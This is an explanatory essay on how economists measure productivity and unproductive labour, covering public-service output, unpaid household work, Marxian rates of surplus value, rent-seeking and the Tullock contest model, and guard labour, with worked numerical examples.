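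### Productivity when output has no price

Valuing output by its costs makes it hard to tell whether technology saves labour in public services. Suppose a benefits office has 100 clerks who settle 100,000 claims a year. New software then lets 80 clerks settle the same number, each working the same hours as before. Claims per clerk have risen by a quarter, from 1,000 to 1,250. But if statisticians estimate the office's output from its wage bill at constant wage rates, they record 20 per cent less output from 20 per cent less labour, and no change in productivity.

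The same method can hide waste. If the office keeps its old software, hires 20 more clerks and still settles 100,000 claims, measured output rises by 20 per cent. Claims per clerk fall by a sixth, but recorded productivity again stays the same.

Including other costs helps only a little. The new software's depreciation would add to the office's output, so measured output per clerk would rise somewhat, but software that cost the same and didn't work would raise it just as much.

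The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024), a collection of drafts put before its advisers, acknowledges in its chapter on prices and productivity that adjusting costs for inflation misses any change in productivity. It also acknowledges that compilers sometimes have to use the number of people employed as a stand-in for output "even when there is no good reason" to assume constant productivity. This happens in some market services too.

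Their preferred remedy is to count what the service provides. Suppose a hospital performs 100 hip replacements at £10,000 each and 1,000 cataract operations at £1,000 each, so each type costs £1 million in total. The next year it performs 110 hip replacements and 1,200 cataract operations. At the first year's unit costs, these would cost £1.1 million and £1.2 million, so output has risen by 15 per cent. If hours have risen by only 5 per cent, output per hour has risen by 9.5 per cent, regardless of any change in the wage bill.

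This method needs an adjustment for quality, which is much harder than counting operations. If surgeons replace a £10,000 operation with a £6,000 one that works equally well, a simple index weighted by cost shows a fall in output. Statisticians could look at patients' health instead, but health also depends on smoking, housing and diet. The drafters advise testing new measures for a substantial period, with experts in the field, and measuring inputs instead if the results are not good enough. For defence and other collective services there may be nothing sensible to count, since nobody can count the wars an army has prevented.

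How much this matters depends on which productivity figure one uses. The American figures for output per hour in business exclude government, so measuring public services by cost does not hold them down, but they also cannot be used to tell whether computers have saved labour in state schools or tax offices. GDP per hour for a whole country includes those workers. If productivity grew by 2 per cent a year in four-fifths of an economy and statisticians recorded no growth in the rest, the average would be about 1.6 per cent, even if the remaining fifth had improved just as fast. When workers leave automated factories for public services measured by cost, part of any slowdown in measured productivity growth may therefore come from the method.

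### The dispute over household work

Marilyn Waring, a New Zealand economist and former member of parliament, made the best-known case against the production boundary in *If Women Counted* (1988). She contrasted a girl in Zimbabwe who fetched water, cooked and looked after younger children with an American serviceman who waited underground for an order to fire a nuclear missile. The accounts classed the serviceman as productive and the girl as inactive. The 1993 System of National Accounts included carrying water as production but still excluded the girl's cooking and childcare.

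Part of this criticism is that the accounts fail to recognise unpaid domestic and care work, most of which is done by women in most countries. Another part is that leaving this work out can lead to bad decisions. The British economist Diane Elson argued that apparent efficiency gains in public services may come from shifting work to women at home. If a hospital discharges patients two days earlier and their relatives nurse them instead, the hospital treats more patients per paid hour. The accounts record this as a saving of labour, although the total hours of care may not have fallen.

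The SNA acknowledges that household services take a lot of labour and contribute to people's welfare. It excludes them partly on the grounds that a household which provides a service for itself has already decided to consume it, so the activity has little effect on the rest of the economy. By contrast, a family that grows maize can wait until after the harvest to decide how much to eat and how much to sell. This reasoning works well for childcare but less well for cooking, since a cook can sell a finished meal. Household services are also less isolated from the rest of the economy than the reasoning implies. *Measuring well-being*, by the United Nations drafters, notes that demand for paid childcare grows when more people take jobs.

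The difficulty of valuing household services is another reason for leaving them out. The 2008 text called it "extremely difficult" to estimate values for them that could sensibly be added to market transactions. The 2024 draft changes this to "relatively difficult", although a summary in the next paragraph still refers to "extreme difficulty". Accountants already make similar estimates elsewhere. They estimate rents for owner-occupied homes, and when a family builds its own house, they value the unpaid labour at local wages.

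The best argument for excluding unpaid household services is that policymakers need a narrower measure. Finance ministries and central banks use GDP to judge tax revenue, inflation and unemployment. If people lose their jobs in a recession and cook more at home, a broader GDP would fall by less, but the government could not tax the extra cooking and the cooks would still need jobs. The drafters add that if household services counted, nearly every adult would be economically active and unemployment would disappear from the statistics. But unemployment could keep its present meaning under a wider boundary, because the definition of work that labour statisticians agreed in 2013 includes unpaid services and reserves "employment" for work done for pay or profit.

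The 2025 edition of the SNA keeps household services outside GDP, but its drafters encourage countries to publish optional extended accounts that include them, and recommend separate figures for women and men. Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) describe how guidance on unpaid work informed the revision, which added chapters on well-being and sustainability. In *Measuring well-being*, the drafters call the exclusion of household services a "significant limitation" when people use GDP to measure well-being. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) still lists unpaid work under the heading "Beyond GDP".

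Extended accounts would change the total and also reclassify some household purchases. If a family buys £10 of ingredients and someone spends an hour cooking dinner, GDP includes the £10 as household consumption. An extended account would treat the ingredients as a cost of producing dinner and the refrigerator as an investment. Leaving the refrigerator aside, statisticians can value the cooking in two ways. They can value the hour at a cook's wage, say £12, which makes the dinner worth £22 with the ingredients. Or they can take the price of a similar restaurant meal, say £30, and subtract the ingredients, which values the cooking at £20.

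Suppose a new oven halves the cooking time and the dinner is just as good. With the wage method, the cooking is worth only £6 and output per hour is still £12, so the accounts don't record the labour saving, for the same reason they didn't in the benefits office. With the price method, the cooking still adds £20, and output per hour doubles from £20 to £40. The drafters also propose accounts of time alongside the money values, which would show the half-hour saved without putting a price on the dinner.

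## How Marxian economists measure unproductive labour

National accountants count nearly all paid work as production. Some Marxian economists reclassify the same official data, counting as productive only the wage labour that creates surplus value for an employer. They treat all other incomes, from a bank's profit to a soldier's pay, as shares of the value this labour creates. They use the results to estimate how much work is unproductive and how much of the working day is "necessary" in Marx's sense.

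Much of this research builds on Shaikh and Tonak's *Measuring the Wealth of Nations* (1994). They start from the fact that eating a meal uses up wealth to keep somebody alive, and nobody calls that production. They argue that armies, police forces and stockbrokers also use up wealth, to protect property or to change who owns it, so they call these activities social consumption. They write that "the issue is not one of necessity", because every society needs such activities in some form.

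### Sorting by owner, industry and occupation

Papagiannaki, Philp and Wheatley (2026), in *Has UK capitalism transformed?*, sort British workers in three steps. They begin with ownership and ask whether the employer sells something to make a profit. This excludes the National Health Service (NHS), state schools, the police and the armed forces. Universities stay in, although most are charities, because they sell teaching for fees.

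The next step is to sort by industry. Marx described a business as spending money on materials and labour, turning them into goods, and selling the goods for more money. On his theory only the middle stage, production, creates value, so manufacturing and construction are productive, while banking and retailing are not.

The last step is to sort workers by occupation, because productive industries also employ people who supervise, guard and sell. A fitter in a car plant counts as productive, but the plant's guards and managers do not.

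All three steps are approximate. The British industry codes are too coarse to separate transport needed for production from transport that only serves selling, so the researchers count all transport as productive. They also count all managers as unproductive. Marx considered the work of coordination productive, but the occupational codes don't show it separately.

The ownership rule gives the oddest results. It counts a nurse in a private hospital as productive and one in an NHS hospital as unproductive, just as Marx's rule puts teachers who give identical lessons into different categories. Under the ownership rule, a government that sold its hospitals would increase the country's productive labour even if the hospitals treated no more patients.

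Computer programmers are a harder case, because Marxists disagree in principle about whether their work is productive. Papagiannaki and colleagues count a programmer in a private firm as productive. They report that the economist Tomás Rotta classes software, publishing and other knowledge products as unproductive because another copy costs almost nothing to make. In *Unproductive Accumulation in the United States* (2017), Rotta finds that knowledge and information make up a growing share of unproductive income and capital. Anyone who counts programmers as productive would describe much of the same growth as an expansion of production.

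### From sales figures to the rate of surplus value

Once the industries are sorted, the calculation takes three lines. Rotta and Kumar (2024), in *Was Marx right?*, use these formulas:

value added in productive activity = output of productive industries − inputs they buy from productive industries

surplus value = value added in productive activity − pay of productive workers

rate of surplus value = surplus value ÷ pay of productive workers

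The first line differs from the usual definition of value added, which subtracts all purchased inputs. Suppose productive industries sell goods for 1,000. They spend 400 on materials and power bought from one another, 100 on advertising, lawyers and bank charges, and 300 on wages. A national accountant subtracts both the 400 and the 100, which leaves value added of 500. Rotta and Kumar subtract only the 400 and get 600, because in their theory advertisers, lawyers and bankers create no value and the 100 is surplus value transferred to them. Surplus value is then 600 − 300 = 300, and its rate is 300 ÷ 300, or 100 per cent. With the accountant's figure, surplus value would be 500 − 300 = 200, and its rate 200 ÷ 300, or 67 per cent.

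The rate also depends on whose wages count as productive. If 60 of the 300 goes to managers and the researcher can identify and exclude their pay, productive pay falls to 240, surplus value rises to 360 and the rate becomes 150 per cent. Rotta and Kumar could not make this adjustment because their international data do not separate supervisors from other staff, and they acknowledge that their rates are too low as a result.

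American data are better in this respect. Tsoulfidis and Paitaridis (2017), in *Capital Intensity, Unproductive Activities and the Great Recession of the US Economy*, estimate the number of production workers in each productive industry by multiplying its total workforce by the share of production workers in Bureau of Labor Statistics data. To get the industry's productive wage bill, they multiply that number by the average weekly wage, by 52 weeks and by a factor for the employer's social security contributions. If an industry has 100,000 workers, 80 per cent of them are production workers on $600 a week, and contributions add 10 per cent, its productive wage bill is 80,000 × $600 × 52 × 1.1, or about $2.7 billion.

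The American estimates also follow Marx's treatment of merchants and add the whole output of the trade sector to value added. If a shop buys cloth at 90 and sells it at 100, they count 100, while Rotta and Kumar's formula counts 90 because it adds up only what productive industries receive. Rotta and Kumar's rates would therefore be lower than the American ones even if they could identify supervisors.

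A more basic objection is that all these figures are sums of money. *‘Testing’ the Labor Theory of Value With Metaphysical Alchemy* (2026), an essay hostile to the whole approach, complains that researchers take ordinary labour costs and rename them "labor values". But Shaikh and Tonak calculated the American rate in both labour time and money, and found the two close together. That supports using money figures as a stand-in for labour time, but it does not show that labour is the only source of profit. Someone who doubts the theory can still accept the rate as an arithmetic comparison between the pay of one group of workers and all the other income from the industries they work in.

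### The necessary part of the working day

The rate of surplus value can be converted into hours. Let *v* be the pay of productive workers and *s* the surplus value, so that their working day produces *v* + *s*. The share of the day that covers their pay is *v* ÷ (*v* + *s*). Dividing the top and bottom by *v* gives:

necessary share of the day = 1 ÷ (1 + rate of surplus value)

For the 43 countries in Rotta and Kumar's data, the rate was around 113 per cent in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. The necessary share was therefore 1 ÷ 2.13, or 47 per cent. In an eight-hour day that is about 3¾ hours, which leaves 4¼ hours of what Marx called surplus labour.

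The value produced in the other 4¼ hours funds the owners' consumption, new machinery, the wages of shop assistants and bank clerks, and the taxes that support schools and hospitals. The calculation does not show how much of this people could do without, so we can't conclude from it that everybody could go home after 3¾ hours.

Necessary labour time depends on wages as well as technology. Suppose a worker adds £20 of value an hour and earns £10 an hour, so four hours of an eight-hour day are necessary. A new machine raises the value added to £25 an hour. If pay stays at £10, necessary time falls to 10 ÷ 25 of the day, or 3 hours 12 minutes. If the workers then win a rise to £12.50, it returns to four hours, although the machine still saves as much labour as before.

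Rotta and Kumar estimate that an Indian worker in productive industry adds 5 per cent as much value per hour as an American one, and earns only 2 per cent as much. The share of the day that covers the Indian worker's pay is therefore two-fifths of the American share. If four hours of an American's day were necessary labour, the figure for an Indian working the same hours would be about 1 hour 36 minutes. This difference comes from low Indian wages and does not mean that India has less work that needs doing.

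### The American estimates

Shaikh and Tonak estimate that the rate of surplus value rose by about 22 per cent between 1948 and 1980, to 207 per cent, and then reached 244 per cent in 1989. They attribute the faster rise of the 1980s to what they call an assault on workers' living standards and working conditions under Presidents Reagan and Bush.

In *On measuring the wealth of nations*, the British economist Simon Mohun (2005) re-examined their method and concluded that the approximations they had used to fill gaps in the data were unreliable and that better ones were possible. His own figures nevertheless show the same trend. The economist Paul Zarembka, in a mailing-list post titled *No rise is s/v?*, summarises them as a rise from about 200 per cent in 1964 to about 300 per cent in 2001. Tsoulfidis and Paitaridis find an average of 285 per cent for 1964 to 2015, and more than 362 per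 cent over the last fifteen of those years.

| Estimate | Period | Rate of surplus value | Necessary part of an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Tonak, US | 1948 | about 170% | 2 h 58 min |
| Shaikh and Tonak, US | 1989 | 244% | 2 h 20 min |
| Mohun, US, as reported by Zarembka | 1964 | about 200% | 2 h 40 min |
| Mohun, US, as reported by Zarembka | 2001 | about 300% | 2 h |
| Tsoulfidis and Paitaridis, US | 1964–2015 average | 285% | 2 h 5 min |
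| Rotta and Kumar, 43 countries | 2000 | 101% | 3 h 59 min |
| Rotta and Kumar, 43 countries | after 2008 | about 113% | 3 h 45 min |

The methods differ in how they treat supervisors and shops' mark-ups, so the rise over time within each series is better evidence than the gap between the American and international rows. In each of the American studies, productive workers' pay has fallen as a share of the value they produce according to the theory.

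Marxian economists agree less about how much labour is unproductive. Paitaridis and Tsoulfidis (2012), in *The Growth of Unproductive Activities, the Rate of Profit*, reported a "sharp expansion" of unproductive activities between 1964 and 2007. In 2017 the same two economists looked at employment separately and found that the unproductive share of jobs had risen only until about 1990 and then levelled off. They think computers had begun to replace office work by then. The unproductive share of wages kept rising until the recession that began in 2007. They attribute this to the pay of senior executives, which rose very fast while the number of unproductive workers did not. Mohun (2006), in *Distributive shares in the US economy, 1964–2001*, had similarly found that after 1979 a large amount of money moved from the wages of productive workers to those of supervisors, with no matching shift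 in hours or jobs.

Measuring unproductive work by its cost therefore suggests that it was still spreading in the 1990s, while counting jobs suggests that it had stopped. The number of jobs, or better still of hours, is the relevant measure of how much work people do.

The distinction between productive and unproductive labour also changes measured productivity growth. On Shaikh and Tonak's figures, American GDP per hour worked rose to 1.9 times its 1948 level by 1989. Their measure, which divides final output, as they define it, by the hours of productive workers alone, rose to 2.9 times. The gap was especially large between 1972 and 1982, when GDP per hour grew by only 6 per cent and their measure by 20 per cent. They attribute the apparent slowdown of those years partly to the rapid growth of unproductive employment, which adds hours to the conventional figure but not to theirs, and partly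 to the effect of the 1973 oil shock on prices. On this reading, technology went on saving labour in factories while more people took jobs in offices, shops and government. But their measure leaves out the labour needed to get goods to buyers, so it understates the work the whole process took.

In this theory, unproductive workers also perform surplus labour, because they can work longer than it takes to produce what their wages buy. Shaikh and Tonak estimate that unproductive workers worked almost the same hours as productive ones, but earned 11 or 12 per cent more at the start of the period and 3 or 4 per cent less at the end. If the rate of exploitation for productive workers was 244 per cent in 1989, equal hours and 3.5 per cent lower pay imply a rate of about 256 per cent for unproductive workers. A badly paid cashier can therefore be more exploited than a machinist, although only the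 machinist's surplus labour counts as surplus value.

### Britain and the world

Papagiannaki and colleagues apply their three-step sorting to household surveys and official income figures for 1992 to 2020. They find that the ratio of unproductive to productive employment fell by more than 19 per cent, contrary to the usual account that unproductive labour grows steadily as a capitalist economy matures. If the two groups had been equal in size in 1992, a fall of that size would have reduced the unproductive share of the workforce from 50 to about 45 per cent by 2020. Wages again followed a different path from employment. Relative to productive pay, unproductive pay, including that of the public sector, rose by 34 per cent up to 2009 and then fell almost back to its old level by 2020.

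They link the growth of productive employment after 2008 largely to self-employment, as firms turned employees into freelancers and the gig economy spread. The fall in the ratio is therefore weaker evidence of a change in people's daily work, because a courier who becomes self-employed still delivers parcels. The ratio is also very sensitive to ownership. In a workforce of 50 productive and 50 unproductive workers, selling a public hospital with five nurses would change the numbers to 55 and 45. The ratio would fall by 18 per cent, nearly as much as the British ratio fell in 28 years, even though everybody would be doing the same work as before.

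Rotta and Kumar sorted 56 industries in each of 43 countries into productive and unproductive. The global rate of surplus value rose from 101 per cent in 2000 to 119 per cent just before the financial crisis, then settled at around 113 per cent. It was highest in Mexico, at 216 per cent, and lowest in Japan, at 75 per cent, so necessary labour took about 2½ hours of an eight-hour day in Mexico and 4½ in Japan. In theory, better technology should raise the rate, but richer countries tend to have lower rates. Rotta and Kumar's main explanation is that workers there have more bargaining power.

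Within individual countries, unproductive activity tended to grow relative to productive activity as income per head rose. Across all 43 countries combined, the ratio fell slightly. The net income of unproductive industries fell from 74 to 70 per cent of the value added in productive ones, and the ratio of unproductive to productive employees also fell slightly, though it rose if the self-employed are included. Both trends are possible because production moved between countries. When a rich country closes its factories and imports the goods instead, its unproductive share rises, even though the factory work has only moved abroad. China's share of the value added in productive activity rose from 5 to 19 per cent in those fifteen years, while America's fell from 30 to 22 per cent and Japan's from 16 to 7.

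### Does unproductive work slow growth?

Smith worried that too many unproductive workers would leave too little for next year's production. Marxists still make a version of this argument, but about profit. Suppose a country has capital of 1,000 and surplus value of 300 a year. If unproductive activities absorb 150 of the surplus, owners have 150 left to invest or consume, a return of 15 per cent. If they absorb 200, the return falls to 10 per cent, and owners have less money to invest and less reason to invest it. Moseley (1990), in *The Decline of the Rate of Profit in the Postwar U.S. Economy*, uses this mechanism to explain why American profitability fell after the Second World War.

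Other Marxists, including Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, argue instead that productive industry stagnates first and unproductive activity grows afterwards. If so, unproductive spending is a symptom of slow growth, and cutting it would not bring growth back.

Unproductive activities can also help to create surplus value indirectly, by raising productivity or demand in productive industries, as Rotta (2015) points out in *Unproductive Accumulation in the US*. A bank creates no value in Marx's sense, but its loan may pay for a machine that doubles a factory's output. Mohun has made a related argument about supervisors, who may get more work out of other workers. The British figures give this some support, since before 2008 a higher ratio of unproductive to productive workers in private firms went with a higher rate of surplus value.

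Tsoulfidis, Tsimis and Paitaridis (2018), in *The Rise and Fall of Unproductive Activities in the US Economy 1964-2015*, tried to determine statistically whether changes in unproductive spending came before or after changes in profit and interest rates. They measured unproductive spending as a percentage of the capital stock. Past profit and interest rates helped to predict unproductive spending, but past unproductive spending did not help to predict profits or interest rates. In the long run, a profit rate one percentage point higher went with unproductive spending about 1.07 points higher, and about 39 per cent of any departure from this pattern disappeared within a year.

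This result counts against the view that unproductive spending drove profits down. It doesn't fit the stagnation theory well either, because spending rose when profits were high and fell when they were low, as if firms hired more salespeople and managers when they could afford to. But the study has only about fifty annual observations, and prediction doesn't establish causation. The profits of banks and retailers also seem to enter both series, which would make the two series move together to some extent anyway.

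The British study finds some evidence that unproductive labour holds back productivity. A higher ratio of unproductive to productive workers in private firms was associated with lower productivity in productive industries, particularly after 2008. But the post-2008 data cover only thirteen years, and the financial crisis could have affected both employment and productivity. The evidence so far does not establish that unproductive labour in general slows growth, and an average effect may not mean much for a category that includes nurses, bond traders and prison officers.

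Some Marxists have proposed different definitions of productive labour. Mohun (2002) replied in *Productive and unproductive labor* that without the distinction between productive and unproductive labour, Marx's theory gives an unconvincing account of how the American economy accumulated capital from 1948 to 1989. That is a good reason for a Marxist to keep the distinction, but a sceptic could equally take it as a reason to doubt the theory.

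### What a rising share would show

A steady rise in a country's unproductive share of employment would show that a smaller part of the workforce was producing goods and services for profit, and that more people were living on what this part produced. It would also suggest that labour freed from production had gone into other jobs rather than into free time, though it would not show that those jobs were unnecessary.

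Tsoulfidis and his co-authors state that the distinction does not depend on how necessary the labour is or whether its product is a luxury. For example, the American industry list classes waste management as unproductive and arts, entertainment and recreation, which includes casinos, as productive, even though most people would give up casinos before refuse collection.

Automation can raise the unproductive share of workers even if nobody takes up unproductive work. If there are 60 productive and 40 unproductive workers, and machines allow 45 people to make what the 60 made, 15 productive workers are no longer needed. If they retire, the unproductive share rises from 40 per cent to 47 per cent (40 out of 85). If they become security guards or nurses in public hospitals, it rises to 55 per cent. The first case may well occur if production is easier to automate than unproductive work. Rotta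 and Kumar find that capital grew by 26 per cent relative to labour in productive activity between 2000 and 2014, but by only 14 per cent in unproductive activity.

Baran wanted a definition that would identify unnecessary work. According to *Measuring the Wealth of Nations*, he proposed in 1957 to call labour productive if a "rationally ordered" society would still need it. He also replaced surplus value with a wider "surplus", the total product minus essential personal and public consumption. By this test, a public nurse would presumably be productive and a factory worker making useless goods would not, whoever employs them. But official data don't record what a rational society would need, so two economists who disagreed about how large an army or how much advertising the country needs would calculate different amounts of unproductive labour from the same employment figures.

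## Work that wins income for one party at another's expense

From the 1960s, mainstream economists developed a narrower notion of unproductive work than Baran's. It covers work that earns somebody an income but adds little or nothing to total output, and applying it doesn't require a view on whether casinos or armies are necessary. If two companies each hire a lobbyist to win the same licence, each lobbyist may be worth the salary to their employer, but their work doesn't increase the number of licences.

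Chernomas and Baragar (2011), in *From Growth Stagnation to Financial Crisis*, argue from a Marxist position that mainstream economists "unwittingly and incompletely reinvented" unproductive labour. The two concepts only partly match, because Marx classed selling itself as unproductive, whereas the newer theory does not class a shop assistant who helps a customer find the right shoes that way.

### Rent-seeking

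The idea came out of a puzzle. Economists disliked monopolies and tariffs, but the losses they measured were tiny. A table that the American economist Tullock later reprinted puts the loss from monopoly in the United States in 1929 at 0.07 per cent, and the loss from German tariffs in 1958 at 0.18 per cent. *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, which Tullock first published in 1967, cites another economist's worry that someone would inevitably conclude from such results that "economics has ceased to be important".

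Suppose people buy 100 units of a good for £10 each, which is what it costs to make. A monopolist then raises the price to £12, and sales fall to 90. The buyers of the 90 units pay £180 more in total. The other ten units would have been worth about £1 each more than they cost to make to the people who no longer buy them, so £10 of benefit is lost. The older studies counted only this £10 and left out the £180, because it merely passes from customers to the monopolist.

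Tullock pointed out that the £180 is also a prize. Firms will pay lawyers and lobbyists to get the monopoly, and others may pay to stop them. Tollison (2012) explains in *The economic theory of rent seeking* that transfers become social costs when people spend real resources to capture them. Burglary works the same way. The stolen £500 still exists, but the burglar's night of work and the neighbours' new locks have used up labour that could have made something.

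Anne Krueger named rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). An economic rent is income above what it takes to keep someone in an activity, and rent-seeking means spending effort to obtain existing income or privilege instead of producing something new. Krueger studied import licences, which were valuable because governments issued fewer than traders wanted. Where officials allotted licences according to factory capacity, a firm with idle machines might still add capacity to qualify for a larger share. Bribery can waste labour as well as transfer money, because it makes official posts more lucrative and people may study for extra years or stay unemployed while they try to get one.

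Krueger's model shows how much labour such a system can absorb. Suppose farm workers earn £20,000 a year and 100 importers can handle all the permitted imports. The quota raises the price of imports, so the 100 would earn £30,000 each. Other people leave farming to compete for licences until the average income in the trade falls to £20,000. The trade's £3 million then supports 150 people, 50 more than the imports need. If farm wages and import prices stay the same, the rents are 100 × £10,000 = £1 million, which equals what the 50 surplus people could have earned on farms.

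The value of the rents therefore measures the wasted labour, provided that anyone can join the competition. Krueger estimated rents in India in 1964 at 7.3 per cent of national income, and rents from Turkish import licences in 1968 at about 15 per cent of gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP. Both figures are rough. For Turkey, Krueger extrapolated from about a tenth of imports and assumed that wholesalers needed a mark-up of 50 per cent to cover their costs. With a mark-up of 100 per cent, the Turkish estimate would fall to about 7.5 per cent. Krueger also had no direct measure of how hard people competed for the rents. If a minister gives all the licences to a cousin, the rents are just as large, but nobody wastes any effort on getting them.

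### Wider categories

In 1982 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed a broader class, "directly unproductive, profit-seeking activities", which bring in income without producing goods or services, directly or indirectly. It includes lobbying for a new tariff, competing for licences under an existing quota, and evading a tariff by smuggling. Bhagwati also showed that such an activity can indirectly benefit a country, much as Mill's unproductive workers could. If lobbyists persuade a government to abolish a harmful tariff, the gain from cheaper trade may exceed the cost of their time.

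Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, applied the distinction to entrepreneurs, whom he defined as people who find ingenious ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige. A productive entrepreneur might introduce a better loom, an unproductive one might discover a legal manoeuvre that diverts other people's income, and a destructive one, such as an extortionist, reduces what others produce. He argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what their "rules of the game" reward those people for doing.

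Baumol took his examples from other people's histories and did not consider the evidence conclusive. Upper-class Romans could respectably get rich from land, lending and public office, but not from industry or commerce, which they left largely to freed slaves. Cicero, who had a reputation as an honest governor, came home after governing Cilicia with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits, more than three times what he considered a luxurious annual income. Baumol thought this helped to explain why Rome made so little use of the technology it had.

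Baumol noted that Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had reached the same hypothesis independently. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991) they tested it by comparing students' fields of study across countries. Countries with a larger share of students in engineering tended to grow faster, and those with a larger share in law more slowly. This is suggestive, but a country that is already industrialising needs more engineers, and figures on law students do not distinguish those who will draft contracts from those who will fight over inheritances.

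### The contest model

Tullock later supplied a simple model of how much rivals spend on a prize. Each of *n* rivals chooses how much to spend, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth *V*, one rival spends *x*, and the others spend *Y* between them, that rival's expected gain is:

V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x

The rival keeps spending until another pound raises the expected winnings by exactly one pound. Calculus gives the condition VY ÷ (x + Y)² = 1. When all the rivals are alike, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition becomes:

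x = V(n − 1) ÷ n²

Multiplying by *n* gives total spending of V(n − 1) ÷ n. For a prize of £1 million:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each one's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £250,000 | £500,000 | £250,000 |
| 5 | £160,000 | £800,000 | £40,000 |
| 10 | £90,000 | £900,000 | £10,000 |
| 100 | £9,900 | £990,000 | £100 |

Ten rival firms spend a total of £900,000 competing for £1 million. If a lobbyist costs £45,000 a year, that is twenty people's work for a year. No firm can do better by changing only its own spending. A firm that cut its spending from £90,000 to £80,000 would reduce its expected gain from £10,000 to about £9,890, and so would a firm that raised it to £100,000. If all ten agreed to spend £9,000 each, they would still have a one-in-ten chance each and would save £810,000 between them, but every firm would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

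The result assumes that the rivals are equally capable, know what the prize is worth, care only about the average outcome, and choose their spending at the same time. It also assumes that losers get nothing back and that the spending doesn't change the size of the prize. Total spending also depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. If each rival's chance depended on the square root of its spending, ten rivals would spend £450,000 instead of £900,000. If officials drew the winner by lot, the rivals would spend nothing.

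The model also treats all spending as waste. That is wrong for a race to invent a vaccine, where the losers' research may still be useful, and for a bribe, which the official can spend.

### Counting the people who trade and guard

Nobody records how many hours people spend on contests, so researchers have counted broader groups. Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, estimated the resources that Americans used for exchanges rather than for making or moving goods. When someone sells a house, the estate agent's and lawyers' fees count. The exchange also takes up the weekends the buyer spends viewing houses, but the estimate leaves these out because nobody pays for them.

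The estimates of the transaction sector included all the resources used by wholesale and retail trade, finance, insurance and property firms. For other industries, they included the wages of managers, foremen, clerks, salespeople, lawyers, guards and similar staff. With a broad measure of government that includes defence, the sector grew from 26 per cent of GNP in 1870 to 55 per cent in 1970. With a narrower measure, it grew from 24 to 47 per cent. Some of the growth came from people paying for work they had previously done themselves.

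Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, counted people whose role is to enforce claims and keep order rather than produce. They included supervisors, private guards, police, court and prison staff, the armed forces, civilian defence staff and arms workers. They also included prisoners, and they counted the unemployed because in their model the fear of losing a job makes employees work harder. They found that guard labour rose from 6.0 per cent of the American labour force in 1890 to 26.1 per cent in 2002, or 21.3 per cent without the unemployed. In 2014, according to the Santa Fe Institute, they put the rise since 1890 at fivefold.

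Supervisors alone made up 15.7 per cent of the labour force in 2002, so the total depends heavily on who counts as a supervisor. Bowles and Jayadev put their share at 11.7 per cent in 1979. In a 1980 survey, the share is 19.7 per cent if a supervisor is anyone who directs the tasks of more than one subordinate, and 10.6 per cent if the person must also have a say in the subordinates' pay, promotion or dismissal.

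The long-run rise is less certain than the recent level. In Bowles and Jayadev's series, the share of supervisors jumps from 1.4 per cent in 1929 to 9.8 per cent in 1948, which accounts for two-fifths of the increase in guard labour since 1890. But the census figures that Wallis and North used, which include proprietors, imply that managers were already about 7 per cent of workers in 1930 and about 9 per cent in 1950. Part of the jump may therefore reflect a change in who counted as a supervisor.

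Bowles and Jayadev also found that guard labour, excluding police and private guards, ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and the United States. Supervisors made up 4.4 per cent of the labour force in Sweden and about three times that share in the United States. More unequal countries tended to have more guard labour, though Bowles and Jayadev did not claim that inequality caused it. They also warned that Switzerland may rely more on informal pressure, whereas an American disturbed by a neighbour's party may be more likely to call the police than the neighbour.

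### How much of it is waste?

Wallis and North rejected the idea that any of their transaction sector was unproductive. In a village, buyers know the seller and can punish a cheat by going elsewhere. A factory that buys cotton from strangers and sells cloth to other strangers needs contracts, inspectors, credit and courts. Without them it could not safely trade on that scale, and buyers would not get the cheap cloth.

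The historian William Parker called transaction costs "sheer, reckless, glorious spendthrift waste". Wallis and North (1988), in *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?*, replied that most of these services are inputs that firms buy or produce for their own use, which GNP already excludes. Subtracting the entire transaction sector would lower America's annual growth between 1870 and 1970 from 3.50 to 3.18 per cent. Subtracting only what finance, insurance and property firms sold to final buyers would lower it to 3.47 per cent.

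This answers the charge that the accounts greatly overstate growth by counting transaction costs as final output, but it does not show that the services were useful. If two manufacturers spend £1 million each on suing one another, the lawyers' work counts as an input in GNP, but the lawyers could still have done something else. Wallis and North also argued that profit-maximising firms incur most of these costs, but the ten rivals in the contest are maximising profit too, and the £900,000 they spend brings no benefit to society.

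The wasteful part is hard to isolate because the same work often produces something useful and also takes income from someone else. An advertisement may tell people about a cheaper product while also taking customers from an equally good rival. A bank's analyst may direct savings to a promising firm and also try to buy its shares minutes before everybody else. Foremen solve technical problems and also watch for idleness, so Marx had the same difficulty with supervision. Wallis and North give the example of an owner who paints a house to hide its defects, which makes buyers spend more on inspections. They admit that this lowers welfare, but their data could not separate it from honest decorating.

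Defensive work poses a different difficulty, because its value depends on what other people do. A lock is worth buying if there are burglars. If burglars stopped stealing and householders stopped buying locks, both sides would save labour, but a householder who stops alone is more likely to be burgled. Measuring the waste would require knowing how output changes when everybody reduces an activity together, but a firm's accounts show only what the activity is worth to that firm while its rivals continue.

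Employers' choice between pay and supervision is a clearer case. A firm can get more effort by paying well, so that people fear losing the job, or by hiring more supervisors. Both cost the firm money, but higher pay only transfers income to the workers, while supervision uses labour. Bowles and Jayadev conclude that firms use too much "stick" (supervision) and not enough "carrot" (pay). It is still unknown how much of the supervision is excessive, and their conclusion would not justify abolishing supervisors who also train people or coordinate a building site.

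### What automation does to a contest

Automation saves labour in production because a firm that can make 600 cars in fewer hours has no reason to use the old number of hours on them. In a contest, however, a firm's chance of winning depends on how much it does compared with its rivals. Suppose ten firms compete for a £1 million contract by sending a regulator studies that cost £1,000 each. In the contest model, each firm sends 90. Software then cuts the cost of a study to £10. If all ten firms still sent 90, each would spend only £900, and any one of them could greatly improve its chances by sending more. In the model, each firm now sends 9,000 studies and again spends £90,000.

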